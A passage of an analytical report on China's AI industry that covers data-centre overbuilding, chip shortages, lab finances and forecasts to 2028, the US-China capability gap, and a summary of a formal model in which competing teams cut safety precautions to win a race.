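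Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing, is the plan's most promising result. Light crosses that distance through optical fibre in less than 2 milliseconds. Companies also go there for cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The energy company Envision opened a campus there in August 2026 and plans to expand it to 2 gigawatts. Huxiu puts Ulanqab's operating and planned capacity at 12.5 gigawatts, about half of China's current total. Most of that must still be planned rather than operating, since the city had only 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025.

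In 2025, the national planning agency began to restrict new data centre projects. It tightened its review of those planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. It also intended to require projects to meet a minimum use rate and have a customer's agreement to buy computing power.

These limits don't seem to have stopped local governments from building. In July 2026 work began on a 5.1 billion yuan centre in Qingyang, in the western province of Gansu, and the eastern city of Jinan was planning a cluster for 100,000 chips. Projects this large could train big models if their owners can get the chips. But one new centre of that size in the west has filled less than 20% of its racks. Average use was still about 30% in 2026, the top of the range Reuters reported a year earlier.

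The government also wants to connect idle centres and sell their computing power through a single national cloud. In 2025 the industry ministry was working on this with the three state telecoms companies and aimed to have standard connections nationwide by 2028. A CAICT engineer said customers would specify how much computing power they needed without having to know which chips supplied it.

Linking the centres into one network is difficult because they use different chips. Software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, doesn't run directly on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* lists this among the main obstacles. A network built mostly with domestic chips could avoid some of the incompatibility. In June 2026, Udinmwen (2026) described a $295 billion plan for such a network in *A massive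 Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*.

Pooling had not solved the problem by November 2026. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference that surplus and shortage still existed "at the same time". He said that places with cheap power lacked customers and that chips sat idle outside peak hours because owners didn't offer lower prices then. A national cloud with off-peak prices could help with both problems, but it would not combine ten small centres into one large training cluster.

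### Where the labs get their chips

Chinese chipmakers can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 3.5 million chips in 2026, including about 1 million made abroad, against demand for more than 5 million. Huxiu estimates that SMIC can make about 2.6 million a year on its most advanced production line, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Without the chips made abroad, the first supply estimate is about 2.5 million, close to Huxiu's.

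Because of American export controls, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have bought Nvidia's workstation chips, which suit simpler work, instead of its most advanced AI processors. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of the next version of the workstation chips, but Chinese regulators are questioning whether the companies need them.

Labs can also rent advanced chips abroad. According to Huxiu, the export controls do not forbid this because the chips never enter China. Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 AI processors in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle. But this option is narrowing. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300, one of its most advanced AI processors.

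DeepSeek is building its own site in Ulanqab. ServerNews (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the site will hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Liang estimates that training a model as large as the world's largest would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. If that estimate applies to the 950DT, 160,000 chips would be about 80% of the number needed to train such a model.

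Liang told investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. But leading models may need more computing power by the time the cluster is complete. An analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027, which could multiply spending on computing power several times.

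It is also unclear how well Huawei's chips will work at that scale. Dolphin Research's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that the chips can train a frontier model. It lists the main difficulties as slow communication and recovery from failures across more than 10,000 chips. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 160,000 has a failure about every 16 minutes, and any failure can interrupt training.

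Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, are more optimistic. They consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, which also suggests that they can be used to train large models, but doesn't show how much computing power a far larger cluster would lose to failures and slow links.

### China's share of the world's computing power

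Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China will have more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Their regional figures add up to about 111 gigawatts worldwide, which would give China about 22%. In 2024 CAICT put China's share of the world's computing power at 26%, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024).

Neither figure measures AI computing power alone. China's share of that is probably below 22%, because a gigawatt of data centres does less AI work if its racks are empty or hold weaker chips. But Chinese internet companies lease around 2 gigawatts abroad, which counts towards other regions' totals.

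### What a local government can order

China has plenty of electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes as its main strength in the AI race. Its builders often finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year. Cities can order buildings, power connections and ordinary servers, but not the chips that SMIC can't make and Washington won't let Nvidia sell. When many cities respond to the same national priority, they therefore build too much of everything else while these chips remain scarce.

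The way officials measure success makes this worse. Huxiu observes that Beijing wanted China to control its own supply of computing power, but local officials report investment, the number of racks and theoretical computing speed. A centre can do well on all three without any customers. AI companies, however, care about how reliably a cluster runs and what it costs to produce a million tokens.

Solar makers, by contrast, could buy enough polysilicon and equipment to expand every stage of production, so they ended up with a surplus of finished panels.

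Liang sees a similar problem among the labs. He told investors that the United States concentrates its resources in about three companies, while China spreads them over too many. In his view, three or four would be enough for strong price competition. Liang has an interest in that argument because his company would probably be among the survivors, but dividing scarce chips among a dozen labs does leave each with a smaller cluster.

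### Will AI agents fill the empty centres?

The idle centres may find customers as people use more AI agents, which consume far more tokens than ordinary chatbots. Sixth Tone compares the centres to "dark fibre", the optical cable that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s and that was unused until later. Running agents doesn't require a large training cluster, and a short delay in reaching a distant data centre matters little when an agent works on a task for an hour.

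Demand is already growing. Rentals of computing power rose 62% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total use has also grown, even though the use rate has stayed at 30%, because the stock of chips is much larger than it was in 2024.

But chips lose their value much faster than cable. Suppose a centre's chips last five years, and it uses 30% of their capacity for the first three years and 90% for the last two. It still wastes 46% of the capacity it bought. Buildings and power connections last longer, so a centre waiting for chips may be a better investment than one full of weak ones.

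Using the idle chips would also do little to end the shortage. Huxiu expects a shortfall of 1.6 million chips in 2026. The 2.4 billion chip-hours that went unused in 2025 equal about 274,000 chips running all year, or about a sixth of that shortfall. Many of the losses fall on local government financing companies, which already have heavy debts.

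## What should we expect of Chinese AI labs in the next few years?

About ten Chinese companies are now trying to build frontier models. Four to seven will probably succeed by the end of 2028, most of them still under private control. Prices for a given level of quality should keep falling, but a glut like the one in solar panels is unlikely while advanced chips are scarce.

### How AI labs compare with earlier industries

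The entries in this table are rough judgements, and the last column gives the direction in which each feature moves the forecast.

| Feature | Ships | Solar panels | Electric cars | Chips | AI labs | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Moderate | Moderate | Low to register, high to build a factory | Very high | Low for a small model, very high at the frontier | Many model makers, few frontier labs |
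| Cost of serving one more customer | High | High | High | Moderate | Small per token and falling fast | Prices follow costs down |
| How long capacity lasts | Decades | Many years | Many years | Many years | A few years for chips, months for a model | Faster exits |
| Local jobs and taxes | Many | Many | Many | Some | Few | Less local protection |
| Dependence on an imported input | Low for simple ships | Low | Low | High | High | Less overcapacity |
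| Ease of export | Easy | Easy, apart from tariffs | Easy, apart from tariffs | Harder | Instant, but hard to charge for | Early exports, modest revenue |
| Differences in quality | Small | Small | Large | Large | Large but brief | High prices for the newest models |

Li Di, who founded the AI company Nextie, told Beijing Business Today that language model companies can't add users at almost no cost, as app makers can, because every token uses computing power and electricity. With a gross margin of 17.9%, MiniMax has little room to cut prices unless its costs fall. But like a solar manufacturer with an idle factory, a lab with a finished model gains from selling it at any price above the cost of running it.

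Local governments have less reason to rescue a lab than a car factory. BYD's 2025 revenue was roughly 800 billion yuan, about 400 times Z.ai's recent annualized revenue, so a lab brings its city very little tax. Most provinces also have no frontier lab to protect. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) reports that talent, money and technical resources are gathering in the capital. A failing lab will therefore probably close or change its business sooner than a failing carmaker, unless Beijing or Shanghai supports it for prestige.

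The chip shortage probably matters more than any other row in the table until 2028, because it limits every lab at once. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and blamed limited computing power.

Differences in quality also give labs a choice that panel makers rarely had. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Price of Intelligence* that some labs compete on cost and others on performance.

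### Why the electric-car survival rate misleads

About 100 of China's roughly 500 electric-car ventures survived, or 20%. China had at least 130 language models by mid-2023, so the same survival rate would leave about 26.

That number depends heavily on which industry's survival rate is used. The shipbuilding rate would leave about 70 of the 130, because the number of active shipyards fell by almost half from its peak. All six of the main solar makers are still in business, so the solar rate would leave all 130. The electric-car rate also compares registered companies, many of which never made a car, with models, several of which may come from one company. And companies such as 01.AI, which stayed open after giving up general-purpose models, would count as survivors.

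The number of frontier labs should be well below 26 because few companies can afford to train frontier models. Huxiu reports that ByteDance is aiming for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion. If staying at the frontier takes either 15 billion or 50 billion yuan a year, Z.ai would have to spend far more than the roughly 4 billion a year it now spends on research.

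| Lab | Money raised or held | Lasts at 15 billion yuan a year | Lasts at 50 billion yuan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 156 billion yuan (two 2026 rounds) | 10 years | 3 years |
| Moonshot | About 50 billion yuan (2026 rounds) | 3 years | 1 year |
| Z.ai | About 21 billion yuan, including 15 billion it hopes to raise | 17 months | 5 months |
| MiniMax | About 9 billion yuan | 7 months | 2 months |

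These figures leave out revenue and some of what the labs have already spent. Z.ai and MiniMax can sell more shares, though that may become harder in January 2027. Huxiu reports that holders of about 40% of Z.ai's original shares will become free to sell then. Even so, at the higher cost, DeepSeek is the only one of the start-ups that could last two years without raising more money.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can probably pay too. Alibaba and Tencent together invested about 120 billion yuan in AI in a single quarter of 2026, although Alibaba planned to sell HK$80 billion of new shares to help fund its spending. With DeepSeek, that makes four companies, and Moonshot, Z.ai and one other, such as MiniMax or Xiaomi, could bring the total to seven.

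Newcomers could further raise the number of Chinese model makers. Gul contrasts three American champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China, and The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes large companies from elsewhere in the technology industry starting to build models. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that a former core engineer on Tencent's models is raising money for his own start-up. Such companies can keep the number high even while fewer model makers reach the frontier.

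### Will AI end in exports, as electric cars did?

Leia Wang expects AI to repeat the electric-car cycle, in which public money attracts too many companies, a price war closes most of them, and the survivors sell at prices low enough to win customers abroad. Chip analyst Dan Hutcheson similarly argues in *China’s Semiconductor industry in failure phase* that China gives an industry more money than it can absorb and then lets the unprofitable companies fail. He notes that almost 11,000 Chinese chip companies closed in 2023 and expects a few giants to remain, as happened with smartphones.

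Wang has good evidence that foreigners use Chinese models. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for the first time. A month later, Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Foreign use of Chinese models is a poor guide to how much the labs earn, however. BYD gets paid for every car it exports, but a lab may earn nothing when a foreign company downloads its model. The American coding company Cursor adapted one of Moonshot's open models, and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, is building on Kimi K3. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3 partly to make money from this kind of use.

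American labs can also respond faster than foreign carmakers could. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. A customer who chose a Chinese model only because it was cheap may have less reason to stay.

Unlike carmakers, the labs still have a growing market at home. MiniMax's foreign revenue more than tripled in the year to the first half of 2026, but its mainland revenue grew more than fivefold.

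Wang argues that foreign governments could slow Chinese AI companies by limiting access to their markets, because the companies need customers more than funding. Such limits would reduce the labs' revenue more than the use of their models, since a government can forbid companies to pay Moonshot but can't recall a model they have already downloaded. Wang is therefore probably right that Chinese AI will spread abroad, but the labs may earn much less from it than carmakers earn from exports.

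### Is overcapacity an advantage?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in Arab News' *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* that excess capacity in other industries helps China put AI into everyday products. A surplus of car factories lowered the price of electric cars, so more people bought them. More than 60% of those sold in China now have driver-assistance features, and each car collects data that its maker can use to improve the software. She sees the same process in drones and industrial robots. China installs about 280,000 of these robots a year, roughly half the world total.

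The first part of this argument is convincing, since a company can't collect driving data without cars on the road. But she gives no evidence that the extra data have made Chinese driving software better than its rivals. Her examples also have little to do with frontier labs such as DeepSeek, whose main problem is too little computing power.

It could still affect what the labs sell. Millions of cheap cars and robots would need small, inexpensive models more often than the largest ones, which would suit a company like StepFun that builds models for devices. Carmakers are used to pressing their suppliers for lower prices and would do the same with the labs. If Zhang is right, AI will spread quickly through Chinese industry while the labs' margins stay low.

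### Will weak demand and political control hold the labs back?

In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), economists Guo and Xu expect China to fall short for reasons that subsidies can't fix. High wages give American companies a strong reason to automate, and the money they spend on automation pays for better AI. China has lower wages, falling prices and weak consumer spending, which Guo and Xu trace partly to the state's control of resources that households and entrepreneurs could otherwise use. They think such a state can produce an isolated success like DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik, but not the long series of inventions that an industrial revolution needs. They put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15%, against 75% for the United States.

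A model that saves labor is worth less to employers where wages are lower. If it saves a tenth of a worker's time, it is worth up to $8,000 a year to an employer who pays $80,000. At a sixth of that wage, it is worth up to about $1,300. Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that China's income per person is roughly a sixth of America's, and that Chinese companies have limited access to rich Western markets, where customers could pay more.

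Revenue figures support this part of the argument. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot together earn about a fiftieth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba's AI products, which include access to other companies' models, bring in only about $7.3 billion a year. But weak demand hasn't stopped Chinese people and companies from using AI. Daily token use reached about 500 trillion in June 2026. Factory prices have also started rising again, though mostly because of energy costs.

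The political argument is harder to test. Guo and Xu write that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, but there have been only a few, and the first began in Britain when most adults could not vote. China has also produced several strong labs since DeepSeek's breakthrough, which makes that breakthrough look less like a one-off success in the style of Sputnik. A single political decision, such as an order to cancel a listing or bar a lab from buying foreign chips, could still do great damage. This risk is a reason to expect occasional shocks, but it is weak evidence about the average lab's prospects.

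### Doubts inside China

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) also collects warnings of waste from many Chinese officials and scientists. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said provinces did not all need to build the same things and warned of overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, made a similar point about tax breaks and direct investment by local governments. By contrast, the party secretary of Guangxi, which has little AI industry, said his province could not be absent from AI.

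The record of idle data centres supports Tan and Pan. Events have given less support to a second group of sceptics, who doubted the models themselves. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, said in 2025 that large models were still far from serving as tools for production. But by the first half of 2026, developers and businesses supplied most of the revenue at both MiniMax and Z.ai. Fu describes scepticism about large language models as the consensus among Chinese experts, but the survey he cites dates from March 2023, before China's first AI chatbot came out.

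Other critics object to how China divides its effort. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI, complains that large models have crowded out basic research. His institute competes for the same money and attention, but he could be right that dozens of similar labs leave too little for other approaches. If officials agree with the critics, they may cut local support for small model makers. That would have little effect on DeepSeek or Alibaba, which don't depend on it.

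### Six forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are this report's own judgement.

| Forecast | Probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Four to seven Chinese companies train frontier models | 65% | Count companies that trained a model from scratch and released it in 2028, with at least 90% of the best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index |
| State investors own less than 15% of DeepSeek | 85% | Company register or listing prospectus, counting public bodies and companies they control |
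| Regulators set a price floor for AI models or penalise a lab for selling below cost | 15% | A published rule or penalty that names AI models |
| Z.ai and MiniMax both have gross margins above 30% | 45% | Their accounts for the first half of 2028 |
| The state arranges a merger between two of the ten current contenders | 10% | A public body buys one to combine it with another, or officials announce that they brokered the deal |
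| MiniMax earns more than half its revenue outside mainland China | 40% | Its accounts for the first half of 2028 |

The first forecast is based mainly on the cost of training. The remaining 35% is about 25% for eight or more labs, which could happen if training becomes cheaper or investors stay generous, and 10% for three or fewer.

State investors now own just under 5% of DeepSeek. At October's valuation, raising that to 15% would cost about 62 billion yuan, more than twice what they paid in that round. DeepSeek can choose its investors as long as private money is available. This forecast is most likely to fail if a market crash forces DeepSeek to accept a state rescue.

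Price regulation is moving forward, but mostly for manufactured goods. In September 2026, the planning agency and the market regulator issued rules for calculating costs (Xinhua, *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products*, 2026). Regulators should use the company's own cost or, if they can't calculate it, the industry average with some allowance. *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the regulator has also promised to investigate the costs of companies that start harmful price wars. An industry average would mean little for AI, where one leading model costs 17 times as much as another. Officials also want AI to spread, which low prices help. The proposed Price Law would cover services, but passing it would not be enough to make this forecast come true.

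Margins could rise or fall. Yan expects MiniMax's margin to keep improving, according to Yicai, but it almost halved in the first half of 2026, and he plans further price cuts. Even with a 30% margin, MiniMax would need $2 billion in annual revenue to cover its research costs, which is two and a half times its annualised revenue in August 2026.

Beijing News reports that the market regulator approved 52 mergers and similar deals in the first half of 2026 in industries prone to price wars, including cars, solar and batteries, but approving a merger is much easier than arranging one. Owners of rival labs have little reason to give up control, and a buyer gains less than usual when it can download the other lab's model. A commercial merger among the ten is more likely, at perhaps 30%. Tencent has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026),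 but it has no votes at DeepSeek that it could use to push for a merger.

MiniMax's foreign share of revenue was 61% in the first half of 2026. If its foreign and mainland revenue both kept growing at last year's rates, that share would fall to 48% in 2027 and 36% in 2028. Mainland growth will probably slow as the business gets larger, so the share probably won't fall as far as 36%, but it is still more likely than not to fall below half.

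### The observation that would change most

A lasting surplus of advanced chips at the leading labs would change these forecasts more than any other observation. The signs would be rents for advanced chips that fall for several quarters and leading labs that offer discounts to fill their own clusters. Idle county data centres are not evidence of such a surplus, because frontier labs can't use most of them.

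Labs would then have the same reason to cut prices as solar makers do. The chance that both listed labs reach a 30% margin would fall from 45% to perhaps 20%, and the chance of official action on prices would rise to about 35%. Cheap computing power would also let more labs afford frontier training for a while, so the number of labs might rise before it fell.

### If AI progress outruns the cycle

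Most of the electric-car start-ups closed over about eight years. Z.ai released six versions of its main model in 11 months, a pace that would produce about 13 more in two years. A forecast based on the car industry may therefore predict the order of events correctly but not their dates.

Efficiency gains could even end the chip shortage without any new chips. MiniMax's token use grew 20-fold between January and July 2026, and Yan says M4 became 55 times as efficient in two months. If each token needed only a 55th of the computing power, MiniMax could serve 20 times as many tokens with about 36% of the chips. The real saving is probably much smaller, because Yan may be comparing M4 with an unfinished version and because training needs chips too. Still, better software can end a shortage much faster than building new factories can.

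Faster progress could also reduce or increase the number of labs. If AI systems do more of the research, a lab with more computing power could improve its models faster than the others, and fewer than four might remain. If each advance becomes cheap to copy within months, small labs could stay close to the leaders without matching their spending. Chinese labs have mostly been in the second situation so far, partly because of open weights, but that could end quickly if the leaders stopped publishing their best models.

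## Does competition among Chinese labs make the race with the United States faster?

Competition among Chinese labs probably makes the race with the United States somewhat faster. American labs lose customers to cheap Chinese models and have less time to charge a high price for a new model. But competition also slows the Chinese labs, because it leaves each with fewer chips and less money for training.

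By most estimates, the American lead is large enough to allow a delay of a few months. Many Americans argue that their country can't slow down because China won't, and they are probably right about a pause lasting years.

### Three different races

The "AI race" can mean a race to build the most capable model, win the most users or put AI to military use, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, Liu reports, but Anthropic's Fable 5 came first in several capability rankings. A speaker on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that American companies are betting on AI that can do virtually anything a person can do at a computer, while China is running "multiple races".

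Price competition matters most in the race for users, because a lab can win many of them with a cheap model that only matches last year's best. It has less effect on the race to build the most capable model, though Chinese labs have to keep releasing better models to stay ahead of each other.

Token prices matter least in the military race, since armies care more about what a model can do. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for export controls, claims that China's military has bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and strengthen cyberattacks, according to gu-log (2026). If this is right, competition has helped China's military by giving it several good models to choose from, though any other army can download the same open weights.

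Chinese labs seem further behind in at least one skill with military uses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Moonshot's largest model significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest leading models.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates from autumn 2026 place Chinese labs anywhere from almost level with US labs to about a year behind. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives earlier figures from the same firm.

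Estimates in months look less favourable to China. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American labs were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The same month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Amodei has an interest in the answer, but the research group Epoch AI gets a similar average from its capabilities index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

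| Source of the estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Average over the year before June 2026 | 10 to 15% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After the September 2026 release | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

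Bloomberg's percentages have fallen sharply, while the estimates in months show no clear trend. Both can be right, because the percentage gap shrinks as a test gets easier for everyone, even if one country's labs are still months behind on harder work. If the best American model answers 94% of a test's questions correctly and the best Chinese model answers 91%, the scores differ by about 3%, but the Chinese model makes 50% more mistakes.

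The size of the gap also depends on the test. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models in the spring, when Bloomberg's measure was still several times as large. Stanford also found that the two countries' models had traded first place several times since early 2025.

Estimates of the gap in months depend on how the models are compared, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Labs release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models score 150 in May and 160 in September, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. China is one month behind if measured against the September model, five months if measured against the May model, and just under four if measured against a straight line between the two American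 scores.

Some experts think the gap between Chinese and American AI has almost closed. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two to three years, and that it was now two to three months. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* K3 trailed only two American models on Artificial Analysis's index, but its weak results on cyber tasks suggest that a high overall score can hide large gaps in particular skills. A gap of about six to eight months on broad tests, with near equality in some kinds of coding, seems to fit the evidence best.

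### How cheap models push American labs

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens, more than twice as much as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A Los Angeles entrepreneur told Liu that the Chinese model matched Claude on about 70% of his daily work. Such competition helps explain why Anthropic dropped its planned price increase and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. It also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, which it could make up by selling 25% more tokens.

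American labs can still charge a lot for a model that nobody else can match. US models attracted the most spending in most of the nearly 30 kinds of task Liu describes, and Chinese models led in only seven. Cheap Chinese competition therefore makes being ahead more valuable, which gives an American lab a reason to release its next model sooner. This is probably the main way China's price wars speed up the race for the most capable model. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has shown that an American lab moved a release date because of Chinese prices.

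American labs seem to take the threat seriously. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that they are "clearly worried" (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Otherwise, he argued, their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. Krikorian isn't neutral, since Mozilla has long campaigned for open software.

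### How methods spread

Chinese labs learn from each other quickly because they publish their research and models and hire each other's staff. Lin describes this poaching as wasteful, with ByteDance and Tencent offering millions for researchers trained by other labs, but researchers who change jobs also bring useful knowledge with them.

Labs also copy across borders through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a better model's answers. Lin writes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have done this with American models, and the White House called it a "deliberate, industrial-scale campaign". Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones. An American lab that develops a new ability may therefore have only about four months before customers can get something similar for free, so it has to release new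 models often.

Copying through distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does much worse on cyber exploits than on general tests. A distilled model may not learn skills that the other model's answers rarely show. American labs are also trying to stop distillation, which is one reason Ahmed expects the gap to widen.

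### Adoption outside China

Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global model downloads in a study that Lin cites, just above the American share of 15.9%. Wang's figure of 41% for Hugging Face in March 2026 is much higher, probably because the two figures cover different periods or count downloads differently. In the 30 days to 7 October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, and they may favour cheap models more than large companies do.

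Lin also writes that roughly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure is probably too high for start-ups in general, because it resembles an investor's 2025 estimate that covered only start-ups already using open models.

Lin thinks start-ups choose these models because they are cheap and easy to get, not necessarily because they are better. He fears a repeat of 5G mobile networks, when Washington opposed Huawei but did not help Huawei's rivals compete on price, which left many developing countries' markets to China. He wants the American government and companies to build Western open models together and agree on security standards for them. More Western open models would push prices down further, so Lin's plan could intensify the race for users even if it reduced China's share.

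### What holds the Chinese labs back

Low prices leave Chinese labs little money from sales to spend on training. Li reports a UBS estimate that they keep 20 to 40% of their API revenue after running costs. In August 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were together earning roughly $2 billion a year, which at that rate would leave them $400 million to $800 million. Two months later, DeepSeek alone raised $15.8 billion from investors. So for now, how much these labs can train depends on investors, and a price war will slow them much more if investors become less willing to fund them.

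Chips are a tighter limit. An analysis cited in an Anthropic policy paper projects that Huawei will supply only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder.

Competition also draws effort towards cheap, popular models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, two of the three most used models on OpenRouter in early October, are low-cost versions. But V4.1 Flash also reduced Bloomberg's gap to 3%. Efficiency helps labs compete both within China and with the United States, because a lab that needs less computing power per task can also get a better model out of the same chips.

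The harm to basic research may be greater. Lin argues that competition in China encourages labs to deploy quickly and neglect research that takes years to produce results. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own and still has to catch up in the basic design of AI systems.

Having many labs also divides researchers and chips among similar projects. Gul sees an advantage in having many labs, because China stays near the frontier even if one or two fail, and outsiders can't easily predict where the next strong model will come from. A single national champion could train a larger model, but officials might have chosen the wrong lab, and few of them would have picked DeepSeek in 2023, when it was a hedge fund's side project.

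### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

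A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

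*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

The table uses *μ* = 1, so the most capable team taking full precautions would only tie with the least capable team taking none.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows capabilities, *e* = 1 | Same, *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if everyone knows them, *e* = 1 | Same, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
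| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 91% | 82% |

In the model, more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of rivals' capabilities all raise the risk of disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to limit its precautions so that the next team doesn't try to overtake it. If its lead is *Δ* and the level of enmity is *e*, it chooses a level of precaution *s* = *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. Adding teams makes it more likely that the top two are close in capability.

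The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then feel safe, so only weak ones take risks. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to win.

With three American labs, *μ* = 1, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 75% if China has one champion to 92% if it has ten labs. These percentages depend on the chosen numbers and aren't forecasts, but the increase suggests that China's crowded market makes the race more dangerous.

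### Where the model doesn't fit

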